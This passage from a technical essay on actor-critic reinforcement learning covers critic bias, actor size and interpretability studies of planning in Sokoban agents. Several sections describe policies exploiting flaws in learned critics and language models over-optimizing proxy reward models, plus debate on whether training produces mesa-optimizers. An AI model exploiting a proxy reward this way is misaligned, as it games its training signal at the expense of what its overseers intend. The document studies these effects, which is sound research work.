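| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
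| Without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Original DDPG | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |

Using the minimum mattered most on three of the four robots. On Ant, adding it alone to retuned DDPG raised the return from 564 to 3,819. On HalfCheetah, the same change lowered the return from 8,401 to 6,470, and removing the minimum from the full algorithm made little difference. Most of TD3's advantage over the original DDPG on that robot came from better settings. The ablations measure only return, so they don't show how much each change reduced the critic's errors.

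### Small actors and pessimistic critics

Taking the lower of two scores can also make the targets too low. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lower score is 0.56 too low on average. The net error in the target also depends on how strongly the actor favours actions the critics overrate.

Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation far preferable to overestimation, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread their low scores. Later authors often repeat this view. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that underestimation may slow improvement, whereas overestimation can push the actor toward actions that only seem valuable.

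But if the actor avoids an action the critic underrates, the agent may never collect the data that would correct the score. Suppose the best action is worth 10 but the critic scores it at 4, and the actor outputs another action, which the critic correctly scores at 6. The three terms of the loss are 6, −2 and 0, so the agent loses 4 each time it makes this decision. The agent can't detect the error from its experience, because the value it gets always matches the critic's prediction.

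In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) found signs of this problem when they made the actor smaller. They trained SAC, which also uses the lower of two critics' scores, on simulated robots. They kept the critics at the usual two layers of 256 units and shrank the actor's layers to 128, 32 or 8 units. The smallest actor had about 1 percent of the usual number of weights. Small actors are useful because only the actor has to run on the robot.

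Performance fell in every environment as the actor shrank. The critics also got worse, although their design hadn't changed. Mastikhina and colleagues compared each critic's errors on its training data with its errors on 11,000 transitions from a separate run with a full-size actor. Critics trained with smaller actors had larger relative errors on the separate data, a sign of overfitting.

To find out why, the researchers trained actors of one size on data collected by actors of another. A full-size actor trained only on a small actor's data performed worse the smaller the collecting actor was. The smallest actor generally improved when it trained on a full-size actor's data, especially in the environments where shrinking the actor had reduced performance most. This suggests that small actors do badly largely because they collect poor data, not only because they can't represent a good policy.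 The effect was weaker for agents that learned from images.

The most effective remedy was to replace the lower of the two scores with their mean or maximum. This greatly improved the small actors in many environments. On the task of making a one-legged robot hop, some small actors outperformed the full-size actor trained with the usual minimum. Using the mean also helped actors that received only a third of their usual inputs.

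Mastikhina and colleagues conclude that small actors cause underestimation, which leads to poor exploration. Their evidence for underestimation is indirect, because they compared the critics' scores with those of agents with full-size actors, not with the returns that followed. A worse actor gets lower returns, so even an accurate critic would give it lower scores. Several other changes to the critics, such as normalizing their layers, also raised the scores but barely improved performance. The success of the mean and maximum is therefore stronger evidence than the low scores.

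These results suggest that the right amount of pessimism depends on the actor. Actors inflate the targets by choosing actions the critic overrates, and stronger maximizers inflate them more. Using the lower critic score partly offsets this inflation, but it can make the targets too low when the actor is a weak maximizer. Consistent with this, Marino and colleagues had to penalize disagreement between the critics more heavily when they used their stronger iterative actor, though they warn that too large a penalty harms training.

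Other recent work addresses the drawbacks of pessimism. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) attributes poor exploration to taking the minimum of two critics, and combines cautious targets with more optimistic exploration. Some of its methods train two actors, which makes the agent less likely to get stuck at a local optimum.

*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) derives how large a pessimistic correction must be to rule out overestimation, assuming that extreme errors are rare. To cover every case, its coefficient must be large enough for the state and action where the critic is most uncertain, so the correction is likely to be more cautious than necessary in most cases.

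### Strong actors and larger critics

At the other extreme, the actor can represent almost any distribution of actions, and training pushes it hard toward high scores. *OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) studied such an actor on simulated robot tasks. For each stored state, a flow policy generates a group of actions, and PPO makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. This update uses the critic's scores but not their gradient with respect to the action.

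The basic method learned quickly, but its actor exploited errors in the critic. Patil and colleagues tested the method on a task in which a robot fits a square nut onto a peg, giving the actor and critic either exact information about the scene or camera images. Training worked when the critic had exact information, even if the actor had only images, but failed when the critic had images, whatever the actor had. The researchers suspect that critics trained on images are less accurate and therefore easier to exploit.

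On other tasks, the robot began to finish faster while its success rate levelled off or fluctuated. Patil and colleagues count this as another sign that the actor was exploiting the critic. This evidence is less clear, because the reward was −1 for every step until the task was done, so the reward itself favoured finishing quickly.

With a strong actor, the critic's scores swung between too high and too low when compared with actual returns at several points in training. One remedy applies an update only if all the critics score an action on the same side of the group's average, and then uses the smallest difference from that average. If two critics score an action 2 points and 0.5 points above average, the update uses 0.5. If one scores it above average and the other below, the action has no effect on the policy. This remedy brought the scores much closer to actual returns and made training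 from images more stable.

With such safeguards, the strong actor outperformed several methods that change the original policy less, especially on precise tasks with sparse rewards, though it did less well on tasks with a human-like hand and more frequent rewards. This result and the success of the greedier critic targets that Oren and colleagues tested show that more maximization isn't always harmful, even when it feeds back into the critic.

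Making the critic larger doesn't reliably reduce its errors. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Dynamic Sparse Training for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, enlarged critics by up to five times in both width and depth while leaving the actor at its default size. On two difficult tasks, making a simulated dog and a simulated humanoid run, performance fell sharply with most network designs. It held up much better when the critic kept only 40 percent of its connections and training repeatedly changed which ones. The researchers attribute the failures to bootstrapping, because a critic trained on constantly changing targets can lose its ability to learn. They measured the agents' performance, so the results don't directly show how accurate the larger critics were.

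### Language models and learned rewards

Language models can be used to compare training a policy on a learned score with searching with that score. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences. They then either trained a language model with PPO to raise the proxy's score, or generated n answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest. With both methods, the true score, given by the large reward model, first rose and then fell as optimization continued. PPO moved the model much further from its original behaviour before reaching the same true score. At equal proxy scores, however, the two methods gave similar results, though PPO's true score was further below the proxy's prediction at first and reached a higher peak. Replacing search with training therefore didn't prevent exploitation of the proxy. In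 *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found similar patterns for picking the best answer and for reweighting answers by the exponential of their scores, an idealized form of reinforcement learning, though they didn't train a policy. The analogy with DDPG is limited, because PPO doesn't follow the reward model's slope and the reward model doesn't bootstrap from its own estimates.

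The size of the policy mattered less here than in the robot experiments. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. One likely reason size mattered less is that the reward model stayed fixed, so neither language model could harm it by collecting poor data, as a small actor in SAC can harm its critic.

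Regularly retraining the reward model on new human judgements would provide some of the correction that a DDPG critic gets from new experience. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final true score by an amount proportional to log k. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes each new reward model is as reliable as the last.

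Aouad and colleagues studied how much the amount of preference data limits the benefit of optimization. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and K measures how far the policy may move from its starting point. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization can raise the proxy's score but has little left to gain in true reward. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true score rose roughly as √(log M), although for the smallest reward models log M itself fitted about equally well. If the square-root law held exactly, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion.

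## What has been found inside trained policies

Researchers can't tell how a network computes its actions just from seeing that the actions are good, as the earlier example of a network that squares its input illustrates. To find out whether a network trained only to output good actions has learned to search, they have to examine its activations, the numbers its units compute, and change these numbers to see what happens. The most detailed work of this kind is on agents that play a puzzle game. Training produced something close to a search in these agents, but their networks are quite unlike a DDPG actor.

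### Does training favour an internal search?

In *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (Conjecture, 2023), Lee Sharkey argues that reinforcement learning tends to produce a second learning process inside the agent. For example, an agent trained on many mazes can keep track of dead ends in a new maze and adjust its route even with its weights frozen, because this learning takes place in its activations. Sharkey lists four conditions for it: the agent's observations correlate with reward, they also correlate with its past actions, its memory persists from step to step, and it trains on a range of tasks.

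Sharkey thinks ordinary training usually meets these conditions. Even a single maze provides a range of tasks if the starting position varies. An agent without memory can learn to store information in its surroundings, though this is harder to learn because gradients can't pass through the environment.

Learning within an episode isn't yet planning. Sharkey expects larger agents to learn to plan too, but calls the evidence weak. The argument he finds most convincing is theoretical. If an agent doesn't know which task it faces, training pushes its policy toward

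P(action | history) = sum over tasks of P(action | task, history) × P(task | history)

A network could approximate this sum by considering a few likely tasks, working out the best action for each and weighing the results, which resembles planning. But if the history makes it 70 percent likely that the exit is on the left, the network could also output "left" with probability 0.7 directly from the history, without working out a route through any maze. Sharkey acknowledges that networks might learn such shortcuts.

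Hubinger and colleagues had argued that training favours search because it favours simple policies, and a search with an objective is much more compact than a list of everything the search would recommend. A 2022 blog post, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputes this on the grounds that compact programs can be very slow. For example, one of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it until it happens to be in order.

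Gradient descent, in contrast, adjusts a network with a fixed amount of computation (the author's example is at most 50 sequential steps). The network can't use the computation that scores candidates to improve its answer directly, so a set of rules of thumb may do better. The author makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, and says the argument doesn't rule out learned control.

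John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected that efficient search methods mostly rely on subproblems and general-purpose heuristics, and spend little effort on listing candidates. The author wouldn't call such methods very search-like, so their disagreement is partly about the meaning of "search".

Small feed-forward actors for continuous control meet few of the conditions in either argument. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) describes a typical example, a TD3 actor trained to make a simulated cheetah run. It maps 17 sensor readings to six torques through two hidden layers of 256 units and has about 72,000 weights.

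| Condition | Why it would favour search | Small feed-forward actor |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A computation can continue over several decisions | None, except what it can leave in its surroundings |
| Repeated computation | The same step can improve a plan many times | Each layer runs once per action |
| Varied tasks | Rules of thumb cover fewer of the cases | Usually one robot and one task |
| Limited capacity | A long list of rules doesn't fit | Few weights, but also few layers in which to run a search |

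The actor meets Sharkey's two conditions on observations, because its inputs include speeds and joint angles, which depend on its past actions and correlate with reward. But if the robot and the task never change, an inner learning process would have little to learn. Iterative actors repeat computation, but only because their designers built them to.

### An agent that benefits from extra time

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid to get each one onto a target. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained an agent on 900,000 levels without giving it a model of the game or a planning procedure. Its network is recurrent, with a memory laid out like the board. In the version that later researchers studied, three layers update this memory three times before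 each move, and the memory carries over to the next move.

This agent solved 99 percent of new levels, a higher share than several networks designed for planning. It trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance dropped by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven. Of the hardest levels, a nine-layer version solved 80 percent in under 48 minutes of evaluation, while a tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94 percent in ten hours.

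In the most suggestive result, Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that its network kept running on the same picture. The agent then did about 5 percent better on medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve. A single-pass actor couldn't benefit either, because it computes the same output however often it receives the same state.

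Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. Sharkey considered their evidence weak for that reason and wanted someone to interpret similar agents.

### Editing the agent's plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent of the same design to do this. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

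They looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square and from which side. The simplest probes read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for the square. They were far more accurate than probes that read the board directly, so the network itself must have computed much of this information about the future.

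Across the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. In some levels, the network first formed a short, blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates plans, though the evidence here is examples rather than measurements. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the predictions became more accurate.

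To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases when the edit concerned its own path, and in 56 to 81 percent when it concerned a box's path, depending on the layer edited. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 4 to 34 percent of cases.

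In tests of versions saved during the first 50 million steps of training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

### Walking in circles to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on their own copy of the agent, using hard levels from a standard collection. Their probe for box movements could predict at least 90 percent of moves 50 steps ahead. When they edited the activations so that the probe gave a different direction, the agent's action changed as intended in 49 percent of cases. The figure was 82.5 percent when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any direction that didn't obviously ruin the level. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded much less often, in 7 and 21 percent of cases on the same two measures. The higher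 figures from Bush and colleagues come from levels built for the purpose, where the agent had a clear alternative.

Six steps of extra time raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 percent. The extra time prevented greedy mistakes. Without it, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in levels that it could solve only with the extra time.

The agent had also learned to give itself extra time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1 points. Most circles began within the first five steps of a level, and the plan improved faster during them than at other times. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps first, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared. In another test, they replaced each circle with the same number of steps standing still. The agent then followed its original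 path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues still concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing plans. They found no sign that it held several plans at once, and a probe for the value of a plan failed. The benefit of extra time also didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, would examine. *Pacing outside the box*, a post by the same team, nevertheless calls the agent a mesa-optimizer.

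### Reading the plan from the weights

The team later found a mechanism for choosing between plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the network's memory by hand. It has 96 channels, each storing one number for every square of the board. They found that 59 of them hold planned routes. For example, one channel has high values on squares from which a box will later move right.

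Erasing what these 59 "path channels" had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for 37 randomly chosen path channels. Editing the channels for box movements redirected the agent in 86 percent of cases, slightly more often than editing with the earlier probe did.

Since individual channels hold the plan, the researchers could interpret the weights between them as steps of an algorithm:

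1. **Start.** The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
2. **Extend.** Each round of computation lengthens the routes, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The weights favour going straight over turning.
3. **Prune.** Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that an alternative can emerge.
4. **Choose.** Where two routes lead a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

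To test the last step, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes. Both appeared at first, but one soon faded. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. They also increased the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, which enabled an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

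### Whether the Sokoban agent is an optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. While the agent is playing, the network builds alternatives, discards the ones that fail and settles on one. It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective, as the 2019 definition requires.

The researchers compare the values in the path channels to Q-values because they rate possible moves and carry information about targets and obstacles along a route. But these values don't fall as a route gets longer, even though the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes only because the shorter one connects first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one. The network therefore has an internal rating that guides its choice, but that rating doesn't include the preference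 for short routes. Someone who requires a single criterion that covers everything the system pursues could reasonably say that the agent doesn't have one.

The result also makes it harder to classify model-free reinforcement learning as amortized. Training fit one set of weights to many levels in advance, but those weights encode a procedure that runs afresh in each level. Millidge doubted that a powerful search could fit into a forward pass without loops, but this network has loops. The result is compatible with both arguments about what training favours. The agent has the memory and variety of tasks that Sharkey's argument requires, and randomly generated Sokoban levels resemble the mazes that the opposing post treats as an exception.

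Planning may not strictly require loops. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, a deep feed-forward network, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that a plan inside a ResNet affects the network's actions. Many layers can perhaps partly substitute for repeated computation, but an actor with two hidden layers has neither loops nor many layers.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, followed up the 2025 study, which Chung had worked on with Bush. They gave groups of language-model agents a trained puzzle-playing network and asked them whether it forms internal plans. Du and Chung had divided the 2025 study into 11 findings, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them without web access. The agents were better at finding representations of future moves than at changing the network's behaviour by editing those representations,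 and they missed that the network plans from both ends. This is only a partial replication, since the language models may have encountered the 2025 paper in training.

### What is known about other actors

The Sokoban agents choose among four moves instead of setting continuous torques, and most of the evidence comes from recurrent networks. Their training used the critic only as a baseline, as in PPO, so the actor never followed the gradient of the critic's output. The actor and the critic were two outputs of one network, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the critic's output depends on how many squares are active in the path channels. If so, the critic depends on the actor's plan, whereas a DDPG actor learns from its critic's scores.

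*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) compares what separate actor and critic networks encode. One example is a robot that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. In theory, its actor needs only two internal states, "accept" and "reject", and can discard everything else, including how much reward is still to come.

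Garcin and colleagues studied PPO agents trained on video games with randomly generated levels. They found that a separate actor's internal representation carried 37 percent more information about future returns than a representation shared with the critic. They measured information about the returns that actually followed, not about the critic's scores, so the result doesn't show whether the actor had picked up the critic's errors. It also doesn't show that the actor uses this information. The study covers only on-policy methods, so it excludes DDPG, TD3 and SAC.

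Yasui and colleagues studied TD3 actors by recording 5,000 steps of the cheetah's running and grouping similar states into ten phases, which followed one another in a fairly regular order. They then fitted a simple model to each phase to see which sensor readings went with which torques. In *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026), they extended the method to two other simulated robots and included actions and next states in the grouping. They describe the phases as something the policy has acquired internally, but their method doesn't use the network's activations. Any controller that makes a robot run is likely to produce repeating phases, because running is repetitive.

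*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) notes that interpretability research on robot policies is scarce. A limited literature search found no study that tests whether a DDPG, TD3 or SAC actor internally represents its critic's score or that score's flaws, though one may exist.

### A test for an actor trained on its critic's gradient

The Sokoban studies suggest how such a test could work. Researchers would start with a critic that has a known flaw, such as a bonus for bending the left knee whenever a light is on, while the true reward ignores the light. They would train one actor on this critic's gradient, a second on an accurate critic's gradient, and a third to copy the first actor's recorded actions. The third actor would learn the same behaviour as the first, but its only information about the critic would come from those actions. If the third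 actor's activations predicted the flawed critic's scores as well as the first actor's did, that predictive success would not be evidence that training on the critic had put a score inside the first actor.

The test would need at least three measurements.

1. **Scores of rejected actions.** Probes would try to predict the critic's scores for actions the actor doesn't output. The score of the chosen action can be uninformative. In the s² example, a perfect actor's score is 0 in every state, so there is nothing to predict. As in the study by Bush and colleagues, the probes would have to beat others that read only the state. They would also need testing in states where the critic's score and the true return differ.
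2. **The effect of editing a score.** If the actor compares actions, raising the internal score of a rejected action should make the actor output that action, and should do so more often than a random edit of the same size. If the score is only a by-product, the edit should have no such effect.
3. **Behaviour in new states.** As in the earlier example of the blue and green diamonds, the researchers would look for a switch. With the light on but another action scoring highest, only an actor that had learned to estimate and maximize the score should stop bending its knee.

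Passing all three would be strong evidence that an actor optimizes an internal version of its critic's score. Failing the first would be harder to interpret, because probes can miss information that is present. Taufeeque and colleagues' value probe failed in 2024, but the next year they found values resembling Q-values by studying the channels and weights directly. The cheetah's actor has about one-eighteenth as many weights as their Sokoban network, so a similar analysis may be feasible, although its units aren't laid out like a board that researchers can read.
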